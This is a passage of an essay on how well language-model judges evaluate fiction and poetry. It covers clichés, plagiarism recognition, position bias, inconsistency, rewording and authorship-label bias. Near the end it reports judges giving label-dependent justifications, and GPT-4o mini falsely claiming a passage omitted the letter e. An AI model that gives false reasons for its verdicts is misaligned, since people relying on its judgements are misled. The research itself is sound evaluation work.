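The choice of collection matters, because machine prose has its own clichés. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) compares machine-written English texts with matching human ones. "Testament to" appears 222 times per million words in the machine texts and 7 times in the human ones. "A testament to the" appears 163 times per million words in the machine texts and never in the human ones.

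Characters' names repeat even more noticeably. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages, and found the same few names, such as Elara and Elias, again and again. Their measure is the chance that two characters picked at random from a set of stories share a name:

SR = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

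Here N is the number of characters and cᵢ is how many of them have name i. If 20 of 100 characters are called Elara and the rest all have different names, SR is 380 / 9,900, or 3.8%. With ordinary prompts, the models averaged 7.3%. When the prompts forbade the usual names, the models mostly repeated other names instead, and used far fewer names that real people have.

A judge trained on similar text might treat these habits as normal, which would fit Tutone and colleagues' earlier finding that a judge gave lower marks to stories whose wording was hard for it to predict. But frequency alone does not explain why models write about Elias. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) traces the lighthouse keeper in the training data of an open model, OLMo 3. His name is uncommon in literature and on the web. Of the 78,958 stories used in the later stages of the model's training, only about 3,053,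 or 3.8%, contained any of eleven words associated with such stories, yet these stories had an outsized influence on what the model wrote. A judge could share the preference without having been trained on many lighthouse stories. An experimenter could test for it by renaming the keeper Desmond in a hundred stories and checking whether the scores fall.

The repetition of Elias appears only across many stories, though, so a judge that grades them one at a time can't notice it. A person who had never read machine fiction would also see nothing wrong with the name. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a more worrying finding from other researchers, that language models can't reliably detect "slop", the general term for low-quality machine prose. But slop covers much more than clichés, so this doesn't show that a model would fail to recognise a cliché such as the beached whale.

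### Fresh phrases and phrases that don't fit

Early tests of originality graded whole stories. In 2024 Chakrabarty and a different group of colleagues published the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, a set of pass-or-fail questions for expert readers. The readers judge the originality of a story's theme, thought and form, and for thought, they decide whether the story is free of clichés. Experts agreed only moderately on originality, with a kappa of about 0.4 according to *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*.

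If a model passes a story that an expert fails for its clichés, the model may have missed them or judged that they suited the narrator. In later work, researchers therefore ask about individual phrases.

For *Death of the Novel(ty)*, 26 professional writers read passages of about 400 words. Fifty came from fiction in *The New Yorker*, fifty from two open models, and ten from GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. The researchers highlighted about half of the expressions in each passage, and the writers said whether each one made sense on its own, made sense in context and was novel. An expression counted as creative if a writer answered yes to all three. The writers could also highlight creative expressions that the researchers had skipped.

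One expression that failed in context was GPT-5's description of somebody saying morning blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". It is grammatical and nobody has written it before, but a reader has to wonder why chairs would be embarrassed. (Some readers will like it anyway.)

Five leading models then read the passages and listed the expressions they thought the writers had marked as novel or as failing in context. The researchers scored the lists with F1, which takes account of both missed expressions and wrong guesses:

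F1 = 100 × 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of listed expressions that a writer had marked, FP the number that no writer had marked, and FN the number of marked expressions that the model left out. Suppose the writers marked 10 expressions and a model lists 12, of which 5 match. Then TP is 5, FP is 7, FN is 5, and F1 is 45. A model can't get a high score by listing everything, because FP would be large.

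| Task | Five leading models | GPT-5, given examples | Random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find novel expressions | Above 40 | 41.3 | 9.6 |
| Find expressions that fail in context | Below 20 | 13.5 | 2.3 |

The models were Claude 4.1 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro, and GPT-5, and they differed little. The researchers conclude that models are much worse at finding expressions that don't fit, and warn against relying on them to find faults in writing.

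The low scores may reflect disagreement among the writers as much as weakness in the models. The published kappa values, 0.78 for novelty and 0.72 for fit, imply that two writers gave the same answer about 89% and 86% of the time. But the writers called only 7% of expressions novel and 8% unfit for their context. If they had applied those labels at random at those rates, they would still have agreed about 87% and 85% of the time. They seem to have marked mostly different phrases, and the models had to reproduce the combined marks of three of them. A fairer target would be the F1 of one writer measured against the others, which might also be low. The lower score for fit is partly due to the task, since GPT-5 got about six times the random score for fit and only about four times for novelty.

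Another result supports the researchers' warning better. They had GPT-5 mark up pairs of passages for which expert writers had already stated a preference. The experts tended to prefer the passage with more expressions that GPT-5 marked as novel. The number of expressions it marked as unfit for their context had no detectable relation to the experts' choices, but it predicted ordinary users' choices in a separate set of pairs. GPT-5 apparently found faults that bother ordinary users more than they bother experts.

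*Death of the Novel(ty)* also tests whether a program could tell creative expressions from clichés by measuring n-gram novelty. This is how rare a text's runs of n consecutive words are in a very large collection, such as a model's training data. The measure did not reliably identify creative expressions, though it should be low for clichés. About 91% of the judgements on expressions in the most novel quarter were that the expression was not creative, and about a quarter of the expressions that some writer found creative were less novel than average. A writer praised "Even when you're here, you're not here", which uses only plain words, for showing a couple's emotional distance.

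The 91% is less damning than it sounds, because the writers found few expressions creative in any group. Rarer wording did make an expression considerably more likely to be judged creative. Counting word runs can therefore flag possible clichés or inventions, but someone still has to read them in context. GPT-5's count of novel expressions predicted the experts' preferences slightly better than the Creativity Index, a score based on n-gram novelty.

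### When a missed theft is only ignorance

Readers recognise a cliché because they have met the phrase many times, but they can recognise a stolen passage only if they have read the particular text it came from. If the last paragraph of Ruth's story came from an unpublished diary, a judge could perceive everything on the page and still wrongly call the paragraph original.

A judge that misses a passage copied from a book it has never read has shown only that it doesn't know the book. This ignorance differs from a lack of discernment because a library or a search engine can correct it. The ignorance still matters. Hume wanted critics to have compared many works, and human juries have given prizes to plagiarised poems.

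Now suppose that Ruth's story ends like this:

> Ruth's soul swooned slowly as she heard the rain falling faintly through the universe.

James Joyce ends "The Dead" with nearly the same words, about snow and a man called Gabriel. A judge that can recite Joyce's sentence but still praises the music of this one as wholly original has failed to use what it knows when reading.

Neither readers who love allusion nor readers who despise copying would share the judge's reason for praising Ruth's last line, because both need to recognise the source. *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (Cameron, 2026) gives a good example of borrowing as art. In Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*, a murderous gang rides into a Mexican village as "horsemen riding upon horses, all of them desirable young men". The phrase comes word for word from a chapter of Ezekiel in the King James Bible that denounces idolatry, so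 it brings in a moral judgement that McCarthy's narrator withholds. A reader can admire this borrowing only by noticing it or being told about it.

A judge could reasonably give the line a high overall mark, since Joyce's rhythm survives the change from snow to rain. An experimenter therefore has to ask about originality separately.

### What models know by heart

An experimenter can check whether a judge knows a source. In *GhazalBench*, Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) gave models one line from a Shakespeare sonnet and asked for the next, using 350 pairs of lines. They did the same with couplets by Hafez and Saadi, two classical Persian poets whom people in Iran still quote in conversation. The models had no web access, and an answer counted if it was correct or very nearly so. In a separate task with the Persian poems, the models had to pick the right line from three in the same metre, where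 guessing would succeed 33% of the time.

| Model | Shakespeare, recited | Hafez, recited | Hafez, picked from three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.3% | 3.6% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.6% | 44.5% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.7% | 9.6% | 58.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 19.7% | 0.7% | 46.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.0% | 0.2% | 51.6% |

A line copied from the sonnets would be a fair test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which could recite nearly all of them. To test Gemma fairly, the experimenter would first have to find lines that it could recite. A poet's fame doesn't reliably predict which lines a model can recite. GPT-5.2 recited 44.5% of the lines by Hafez and only 2.6% of those by Saadi, although both are among the most celebrated poets in Persian.

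A model may know a line that it fails to recite. GPT-5.2 picked out the right line by Saadi 85.5% of the time. It may have got some of these right by judging which line best fit the first, but a judge that can pick out a line may also be able to recognise it in a copied passage. Training a model to be an assistant may also make it less likely to recite. In a small comparison by Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh, the untuned version of Gemma2-9B completed 20.6% of Shakespeare's lines and the assistant version 4.6%, although the two received different prompts.

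A model can identify a book without being able to reproduce its text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes giving Llama 3.1 70B the first paragraph of the novel *Sandman Slim*. The continuation contained nothing that the researchers could identify as copied from the book, but it included the title and the hero's name. Such a model might recognise the opening paragraph if it appeared in another writer's story, but miss a paragraph copied from a later chapter. The check therefore has to use the copied passage itself, or the lines just before it.

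### Planting a stolen passage

A proper test would put three kinds of passage into otherwise new stories: famous ones with the names changed, obscure published ones, and newly written ones in a similar style. The tester would have the judge mark each story overall and for originality, and then ask whether any of it came from another work.

The experimenter would use a separate conversation to test whether the judge was familiar with each source. The judge could be asked to continue the passage, choose the true continuation from several, or fill in a character's missing name, a method that *Experimental Narratives* (2023) used to find out which stories GPT-4 was familiar with. The conversations should be separate because a judge that had just recited Joyce would still have that text in its context when it graded.

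| Passage in the story | Does the judge know the source? | What it means if the judge calls the passage original |
|---|---|---|
| Famous, names changed | Yes | It failed to use what it knows |
| Obscure | No | It is ignorant of the source |
| Newly written | There is none | It is right |

A passage's row depends on the result of the knowledge check, because a model may fail to identify a famous passage or may be able to identify an obscure one. The new passages show whether a judge labels every passage as copied.

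The originality marks give a second measure:

effect of recognition = (average mark for copies the judge doesn't know) − (average mark for copies it knows)

If copies of unfamiliar passages average 8.2 for originality and copies of familiar ones average 8.0, the judge has deducted only 0.2 points for copying it could have recognised. This comparison requires the two sets to be equally well written, so readers who know none of the sources would need to rate them first. Recognition could also raise the score if the judge rates a copied sentence more highly because of Joyce's reputation, as the judge that Moëll tested may have done with famous passages.

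No published experiment appears to have given a judge copied literary passages and recorded its scores. The closest literary evidence comes from Cameron, who wanted to know whether models find biblical echoes in McCarthy by reading or by remembering what scholars have written. Cameron had a language model write new passages in McCarthy's style, four with a planted echo of the King James Bible and three without. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then looked for allusions.

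All three models named the right source for all four planted echoes. One passage took Christ's remark that the hairs of your head are all numbered and applied it to sparrows instead of people, and GPT-5 pointed out the switch. The models' nine answers on passages without an echo included only one false alarm, which GPT-5 marked as uncertain. These models can recognise a borrowed phrase in unfamiliar prose, since the passages were only minutes old and no scholar could have discussed them.

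But the prompt asked for literary or biblical allusions, and the verses were among the best known in English. A judge grading a story gets no such hint. Each model also saw each passage only once and wasn't asked to grade it. The experiment shows that a judge built on one of these models should be able to recognize a famous verse, but not whether it would mention the verse or take it into account when marking a story for originality.

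Research on machine-written scientific proposals shows how much detecting plagiarism depends on having the source at hand. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) had GPT-4o disguise the ideas of 480 published papers as new proposals, then tested whether two models could detect the plagiarism.

| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
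| The proposal and a search tool | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Both models usually recognised the resemblance when the source was in front of them, so their main difficulty was finding the source. GPT-4o may have done better from memory because it had written the disguised versions. Gupta and Pruthi didn't check separately which papers the models had learned, so the 1.3% could mostly reflect gaps in what they had learned. All the proposals in this test were plagiarised, so a model could have scored 100% by flagging every one. A disguised method is harder to recognise than a copied sentence, so a literary judge might do much better at spotting sentences copied from Joyce.

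Whether human experts notice copying also depends on whether they are looking for it. Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 researchers to assume that machine-written research documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources. They found substantial copying in 24% of 50 documents, which the original papers' authors confirmed. One of those documents was a sample proposal from an earlier study, whose expert reviewers had rated proposals for novelty without looking for plagiarism. A literary judge that misses a copied passage when grading should therefore be asked directly about copying. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model to assess copied style in fiction, but it also supplies the source passage, so it tests whether the model can compare two passages rather than recognise a copied one unaided.

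A judge can even reward a writer for leaving a source uncredited. In a pilot for *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), also on research ideas, a model judge treated a citation as a sign that the idea lacked originality. Giving such judges a search tool did not remove the problem. A literary version of the test would submit Ruth's story twice, once as it stands and once with a note crediting the last line to Joyce. If the judge could recognise the line from "The Dead" but marked down only the credited version for originality, it would be penalising the note, since both versions borrow the line.

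## Do verdicts stay the same when only irrelevant things change?

A model judge may be right to change its score when somebody rewords a poem, though people often complain about judges that do this. Thomas Gray's line "The curfew tolls the knell of parting day" means roughly that the evening bell is marking the end of the day. A judge that gave the line and that summary the same score would have missed nearly everything in the line, including the suggestion of a funeral in "knell".

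The critic Cleanth Brooks argued in "The Heresy of Paraphrase", a chapter of *The Well Wrought Urn* (1947), that a poem isn't a statement with attractive wording added, so nobody can remove the wording and still have the poem. He accepted paraphrase as shorthand for talking about a poem, provided readers didn't mistake it for the poem's core. On his view, rewording a poem produces a different text with different merits, so a judge ought to be free to score it differently.

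A fair invariance test therefore keeps the poem the same and changes something around it. Fluri and colleagues didn't face this problem when they paraphrased forecasting questions, because a question can be reworded without changing which probability is being requested. A judge's instructions can also be reworded without changing their meaning.

### Changes that leave the merit alone

| Change | Does it leave the text's merit as it was? |
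|---|---|
| Running the same prompt again | Yes |
| Swapping the order of two texts, or calling them 1 and 2 instead of A and B | Yes |
| Putting the rubric after the text instead of before it | Yes |
| Rewording the instructions or the rubric | Yes, if both wordings ask for the same thing |
| Asking about several criteria together or one at a time | Yes, if the criteria stay the same |
| Changing where lines break | Usually in prose, but not in verse |
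| Correcting spelling, capitals or punctuation | Doubtful, especially in verse |
| Changing the author's name | Disputed |

An experimenter who wants to test whether layout matters could easily damage a poem by accident, for instance by pasting it through a program that joins up its lines. William Carlos Williams's "The Red Wheelbarrow" is a single sentence of sixteen words, and much of its effect comes from where the lines stop. Spelling and punctuation can matter too. William Blake wrote "Tyger" with a y, and many readers think Emily Dickinson's first editors damaged her poems by tidying up her dashes. In prose, the spelling of a character's speech may be what gives the character a voice.

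Rewording the instructions also requires care to keep the question the same. "Which poem is better?" and "Which poem has more literary merit?" are close enough for most purposes. "Which poem is more creative?" is a different question, as shown by the judge that chose scrambled stories when asked about creativity.

### What a changed verdict proves

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of stories, reading each pair in both orders, and picks a different winner in 30 pairs when the order is reversed. It has given 200 verdicts. Take any taste that puts one story in each pair above the other. In each of the 30 changed pairs, the judge has named both stories as the winner, once each, so this taste contradicts exactly one of the two verdicts. That makes 30 wrong verdicts. In the other 70 pairs, the judge may have been right both times or wrong both times. If f is the share of pairs in which the winner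 changes, then:

f/2 ≤ share of verdicts that are wrong ≤ 1 − f/2

If f is 30%, between 15% and 85% of the verdicts are wrong. We can calculate this range without knowing which stories are better. Readers with opposite tastes would disagree about which verdicts were wrong, but they would all find that at least 15% were.

Exact ties are still an exception when the judge has to pick a winner. If the two texts were equally good by some taste in 10 of the 30 changed pairs, the minimum for that taste would fall to 20 wrong verdicts, or 10%. Letting the judge declare a tie restores the original minimum.

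Near-ties are harder to deal with. If a reader likes one story very slightly more than another, the opposite verdict is wrong by that reader's standard, but the mistake hardly matters. The bound gives the number of errors but not how serious they are. A reversed verdict is more worrying when few readers would rank the two texts close together, as with the short and long passages about Ruth's boat.

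A verdict can change when two stories swap places because the judge consistently favours one position, or because its verdicts vary between runs even when the prompt stays the same. If a judge picks story A 80% of the time wherever A appears, two runs will name different winners 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even though the order has no effect.

To separate the causes, the experimenter also has to repeat each prompt unchanged. Let p be the chance that the judge picks A when A comes first, and q the chance when A comes second. The two rates of disagreement are:

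between orders: p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

between identical runs, averaged over both orders: p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

Subtracting the second from the first leaves (p − q)², the square of the effect of position. If winners change in 30% of pairs when the order is reversed and in 10% when nothing changes, the difference is 0.20. Its square root is about 0.45, so switching a story's position typically changes its chance of winning by about 45 percentage points.

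Random variation and steady bias need different remedies. Asking many times and taking the majority verdict removes most of the random variation, but a steady bias remains unless the experimenter also varies the order.

### The first text and the blank page

Judges vary widely in how much the order of the answers affects their verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* tests 21 judges, including models from as late as spring 2026, on pairs of answers to general questions. A judge that reads every pair in both orders and never declares a tie should pick the first answer exactly half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.2 percentage points away from half and Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.4 points away, while GPT-5.4 was 8.3 points away, Gemini 2.5 Flash 12.5 and the small model Qwen 3 8B 19.2. The last two also had test-retest reliability above 0.95, so they were repeating a bias, with little random variation.

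If a judge sees each pair in both orders and picks one position more than half the time, some of its verdicts must be wrong. Assuming Qwen 3 8B always named a winner, it picked one position 69.2% of the time, so it must have changed its winner in at least 38.4% of pairs when the order was swapped. One of the two verdicts on each of those pairs is wrong, which makes at least 19.2% of all its verdicts wrong.

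A judge with an average position bias near zero can still change its verdict every time the two texts are swapped. This would happen if it always chose the first text in half of the pairs and the second in the other half. A milder version of this seems to happen in creative writing. selfhypnosis-ai's *Qwen3.5-4B-Creative-Writing-Judge* (2026) is a small model trained to compare stories. In a tournament among 101 writing models, it favoured the first position only slightly, by 52.3% to 47.7%. But on 500 pairs of similar quality, it preferred the same text in both orders only 79.4% of the time, so at least 10% of its verdicts on those pairs were wrong.

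The true share of wrong verdicts is probably higher. The developers took Claude's scores as the right answers, and the judge agreed with them in both orders for 59.8% of pairs. If Claude's scores were right, about 30% of the judge's verdicts were wrong, three times the minimum. These were hard pairs, in which Claude's two scores differed by only 5 to 10 points.

A judge can also be tested on pairs that give it nothing to prefer. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, named after the small current that a light detector gives off even in total darkness, which engineers measure before they trust a reading. The researchers showed three open models pairs of empty answers, pairs containing only spaces and pairs of identical answers, and told the models that they could declare a tie. Llama 3.1 8B named a winner in 67% of 120 trials, while the two Qwen models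 never did.

A judge that named a winner between two identical poems would be wrong whatever its taste. Few people would notice this error in ordinary use, because they rarely ask a judge to compare a poem with itself.

Usami and colleagues then wrote 60 pairs of answers that met the same checklist items in different words. Each judge read every pair in both orders. The paper's percentages correspond to these numbers of pairs.

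| What the judge did over the two orders | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the same text twice | 2 | 27 | 0 |
| Chose the same position twice | 58 | 32 | 5 |
| Named a winner once and declared a tie once | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| Declared a tie twice | 0 | 0 | 34 |

Llama and the smaller Qwen model both named a winner in almost every trial. Llama's choices depended almost entirely on position. In 27 pairs, however, the smaller Qwen model chose the same text both times, so it had some fairly stable preference about wording. Usami and colleagues treat that preference as a nuisance because only the checklist was supposed to count. But a judge of poetry should respond mostly to wording, so the same behaviour there could be a sign of discernment.

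For this reason, the idea of an equal-quality pair doesn't carry over to literature, where two different poems are equally good only by some tastes, but the error bound still applies. Since the judges could declare a tie, at least one verdict on every pair in the two middle rows is wrong, even if the texts weren't equal. So at least 48% of Llama's verdicts were wrong, as were at least 28% of the smaller Qwen model's and 22% of the larger one's.

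When the researchers told the larger model more firmly to declare a tie if answers differed only in wording or style, it improved, declaring a tie in all 60 such pairs. But when one answer met one more item on the checklist, the model picked it only 50% of the time, down from 94%, and called the rest ties. It never picked the worse answer under either instruction. The stricter wording made the model more cautious but no better at seeing small differences. Telling a judge to be harsh may similarly change its severity without changing its discernment.

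### Asking the same question twice

A judge's verdict can change even when nothing else does. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. Three of the pairs were answers to writing tasks. On average, a model's verdict differed from its own majority verdict in 13.6% of trials. A minority of pairs accounted for most of these differences, and the rate for a typical pair was only 4% to 6%.

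The pairs were deliberately close in quality. When the models scored the answers separately, one set averaged 9.3 out of 10 and the other 9.4, so many of the changed verdicts probably involved near-ties. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so some of the apparent inconsistency may have been an effect of position. Setting the models' randomness to zero cut the rate to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. At the normal setting, a majority vote needed an average of 11 trials to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50.

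In a small literary experiment, Otsuka (2025), in *Subjective Evaluation Profile Analysis of Science Fiction Short Stories*, had six models score ten new stories in seven separate sessions on the same day. Otsuka measured each model's consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which is 1 if the sessions agree perfectly. Alpha rises with the number of sessions, so a respectable value can hide weak agreement between any two of them. The average correlation r between two sessions follows from alpha (α) and the number of sessions, k:

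r = α / (k − (k − 1)α)

| Judge | Alpha over seven sessions | Implied correlation between two sessions |
|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grok 3 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.35 | 0.07 |

Otsuka calls o3's consistency moderately high, but scores from a single run would be only loosely related to those from a second. Gemini's scores were almost unrelated from one session to the next.

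The instructions probably made this worse by banning ties and requiring at least 10 points between the best and worst stories. Otsuka had written all ten with help from the same two models, so the stories may have been fairly alike, and a judge that found them nearly equal would have had to invent differences. NotebookLM's perfect score may overstate its consistency. Its seven sets of scores were identical, which could mean that it was very steady or that the service had stored its first answer and returned it six more times.

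### Rewording the question

The best test of whether rewording a question changes literary verdicts uses very short texts. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, collected 200 of them in Persian, half written by people and half by GPT-3.5. One reads, in translation, "The sea of my heart is overflowing with the waves of your eyes." For each of three qualities, they used a judge that had matched human ratings of it well. They first asked about each quality separately, then compared those scores with the scores after they reworded the questions or asked them together.

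| Quality | Judge | Correlation after rewording | Correlation when asked together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Fluency (variety of ideas) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Elaboration | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.36 | 0.54 |

A correlation of 0.33 means that the new wording put the texts in a very different order. The poems hadn't changed, so Brooks's argument doesn't justify the difference. For comparison, a simple count of the distinct words in each text, leaving out common words such as "the", had a correlation of 0.67 with people's ratings of elaboration. The count therefore matched human ratings more closely than Claude's two sets of scores matched each other.

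But the experiment didn't measure how much the scores change when the same question is asked twice. The judges used a three-point scale, so many texts must share a score, and a few changed scores can alter the order a lot. If Claude's scores would correlate at only 0.5 with a second set from identical questions, rewording did much less harm than the table suggests. "Fluency" is also ambiguous. In this research it means variety of ideas, but a judge could read a slightly different wording as a question about smoothness.

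Yagubyan's test of rewording controls better for random variation between trials. It used two prompts that asked for the same thing, ran 20 trials with each, and compared the majority verdicts. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of those changes may still have been due to chance, because even a majority of 20 is unstable when two answers are nearly tied.

The Persian results also show that a judge's answer about one quality can depend on which other qualities it is judging. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined how a judge's scores on separate criteria relate to its overall verdict. Four models compared answers from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of general requests, on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The study tried to predict that verdict from the five criteria, first with a weighted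 sum and then with a formula that also let the criteria interact.

The share of the variation in verdicts that neither formula explained was 26% for GPT-4o-mini and 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, it was 71% when the model reasoned first and about 90% when it didn't. Something other than the stated criteria apparently decided many of the verdicts.

Brooks would have been less troubled by this in a judge of poetry. If a poem's merit lies in how its parts work together, we shouldn't expect to calculate it from separate marks for imagery and rhythm. A critic may reasonably think that a poem with dull images and a clumsy rhythm succeeds. That defence is weaker for a judge of general answers whose instructions list what matters. It also doesn't fit the researchers' other main finding, that most pairs of criteria produced almost the same ranking, with correlations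 above 0.93. The judges seem to have hardly distinguished between the qualities they were asked to assess.

### Steady rankings from unsteady verdicts

Feuer and colleagues found that much of this disorder disappeared in the final leaderboard. Arena-Hard converts verdicts into ratings of the competing models, using a method similar to chess ratings. After the conversion, the five criteria explained more than 99% of the variation. Scoring the criteria one at a time changed the raw numbers a lot but left the models in the same order.

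Unreliable verdicts can produce a reliable ranking when they are averaged over many stories. Suppose a judge picks the better writer's story only 60% of the time. Over 32 stories, that writer will win a majority about 83% of the time, and over 320 stories, almost always. But averaging cancels only random variation. If the judge consistently favors long stories, adding more stories will make the wrong ranking more stable.

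Judgemark, a test for judges of creative writing, has the same weakness. In the early version described on EQ-Bench's *Judgemark* page, a judge scores pieces by 19 writing models on 36 criteria. The judge does well if its scores spread the writing models out, distinguish them reliably and agree with existing leaderboards. EQ-Bench warns that results vary between runs because each writing model contributes only 19 pieces.

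The developers of the small creative-writing judge borrowed their measures from Judgemark v4, a newer version. One is omega-squared, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from which model wrote the story. The other is Cliff's delta, which is 1 if every rating of one writer is above every rating of another and 0 if neither writer tends to come out ahead. The combined score is:

100 × (½ω² + ½δ) / 0.75

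The judge's ω² was 0.68 and its average δ was 0.64, for a score of 87.9. The developers also ran a new tournament on each of ten random samples of writing prompts. The writer's identity accounted for 90% of the variation in ratings, so the leaderboard hardly depended on the choice of prompts. But the same judge changed its preference in one in five close pairs when the order of the texts changed.

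A high score on Judgemark shows that a judge responds to something that differs between writers. If some models usually write longer stories than others, a program that counted words could also score well. Judgemark's measures are useful to anyone who wants a repeatable ranking, but they can't show whether the judge understood the stories.

### Who wrote it?

Experiments leave little doubt that an author's name affects how judges rate a story, though critics have argued for decades about whether it should. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells the same trivial anecdote about a man on a bus in 99 ways. They took 30 of the versions in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest one in the same 30 styles.

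The evaluators, 556 people and 13 models, saw both passages for a style and chose the one that matched it better. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels and some saw swapped labels. These are the percentages of choices that went to GPT-4's version.

| Labels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. All 13 models showed a larger effect than the average for people. The original labels named Queneau, but his fame probably doesn't explain the models' results. The effect was about as large when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and when they contrasted a human with an award-winning AI.

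In a second experiment, 14 models judged Queneau's versions against those written by all 14 models. Swapping the labels reversed the verdict in 32.5% of 5,846 comparisons. If the label is irrelevant, one verdict in each reversed pair must be wrong, so at least 16% of all the verdicts were wrong. Some of the reversals must be random, since models in the first experiment didn't always agree with themselves over three identical runs. But random reversals should go equally in both directions. The share of choices going to the machine version rose from 39.9% with correct labels to 65.7% with swapped ones, which implies that about nine in ten reversals favoured the text labelled as human.

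In "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946), W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued that a poem should not be judged by what its author meant to do. Two decades later, Roland Barthes's "The Death of the Author" also argued against relying on the author. On this view, identical words have identical merit, so a judge that scores them differently has made a mistake.

The best reply may be Jorge Luis Borges's story about Pierre Menard, a twentieth-century Frenchman who writes a few chapters that match *Don Quixote* word for word. The narrator finds them richer than the original. Borges is joking, but he has a point, because Spanish that came naturally to Cervantes is an affectation in Menard. Readers also need some idea of who is speaking to recognise irony. And many admire a work partly as an achievement, as they might value a handmade bowl above an identical one from a factory.

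The label can also serve as evidence, since a reader who isn't sure whether a passage is good may reasonably consider its author's record. But this can't justify the models' behaviour here, because without labels they chose the human and machine versions about equally often, which gave no reason to expect the passage labelled human to be better.

Whether a preference for stories labelled as human-written counts against a judge depends on what the experimenter asked it to do. If origin may count towards merit, the label is a relevant difference, and a judge can prefer a story labelled as human-written to the same story labelled as machine-written without being inconsistent. That preference is a taste many people share. If the judge was asked to score only the words, the same preference is a failure to follow its instructions.

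In *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026) gave four models three Italian stories that ChatGPT had written in the manner of Roald Dahl, with a label crediting each to a person, an AI or both. Each model filled in a questionnaire with several kinds of question 100 times for every combination of story and label, 3,600 times in all across the four models. The last column gives the label's effect as a share of the scale's full range.

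| Question | Human label | AI label | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it beautiful? (1–7) | 5.34 | 4.92 | 7% |
| Is it exciting? (1–7) | 3.21 | 2.55 | 11% |
| Should schools teach it? (1–5) | 4.21 | 3.64 | 14% |
| Would critics think it important? (1–5) | 3.09 | 2.41 | 17% |
| Could it win a literary prize? (1–5) | 3.09 | 2.35 | 19% |

The label mattered most on questions where authorship is plainly relevant. A machine-written story is less likely to win a prize, whatever its merits, so the models may have predicted this correctly. Another question, about how inclusive the story was, included an instruction to consider the stated authorship. It is harder to see why a machine's name should make the same words less exciting, though a reader who values human effort might sincerely find them so. These averages come from only three stories and may not hold for other fiction.

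The label made little difference to the models' answers to factual questions. They reported violence in 33.0% of questionnaires with a human label and 30.7% with an AI label. This fits the idea that the models detected the same things in the stories but judged them differently.

Haverals and Martin's results are harder to excuse. Whether a passage sounds Cockney has little to do with who wrote it, and the models justified their choices by the wording. They chose GPT-4's Cockney version, which uses slang but mostly ordinary spelling, in 9 of 39 trials with correct labels and 35 of 39 with the labels swapped. One model, shown the correct labels, praised the rival version's phonetic spelling for its commitment to the accent. Another, shown the swapped labels, called that spelling nearly incomprehensible. Either opinion of the spelling is defensible, but a judge whose opinion depends on the label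 isn't giving its real reason.

One of the exercises, a lipogram, has a right answer however much a reader values human authorship, because the text must leave out a chosen letter, in this case e. The translation of Queneau's version never uses e, while GPT-4's version uses it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 trials when it was correctly labelled and in 23 of 36 when it was labelled as human-written. People went the other way, from 12 of 31 to 6 of 33, though with so few trials that may be chance. GPT-4o mini justified choosing GPT-4's version by claiming that it left out e throughout.

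## Do human readers pass the same tests?

Heilig found that nonsense could sway OpenAI's models, and Henry Shevlin suspected that it would sway people in much the same way. If he is right, failing such a test doesn't by itself show that a model lacks something competent readers have.

How much a failure shows depends on how often competent readers fail too. Take the test with 40 pairs, in which a judge must pick the original at least 26 times to rule out guessing. A judge that can't tell the versions apart will fail it 96% of the time. The strength of a failure as evidence is the ratio

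P(fail | can't tell the versions apart) / P(fail | reads as well as a competent person)

If 5% of competent readers fail, the ratio is 19, which makes a failure strong evidence that the judge can't tell the versions apart. If half fail, the ratio is only 1.9. That many human failures could also mean the test is unsound, because the spoiled versions aren't worse.

A judge's error is still an error when human readers make it too, and writing models that learn from the judge's verdicts can still pick it up. The human results matter only for deciding whether the judge lacks an ability that people have.

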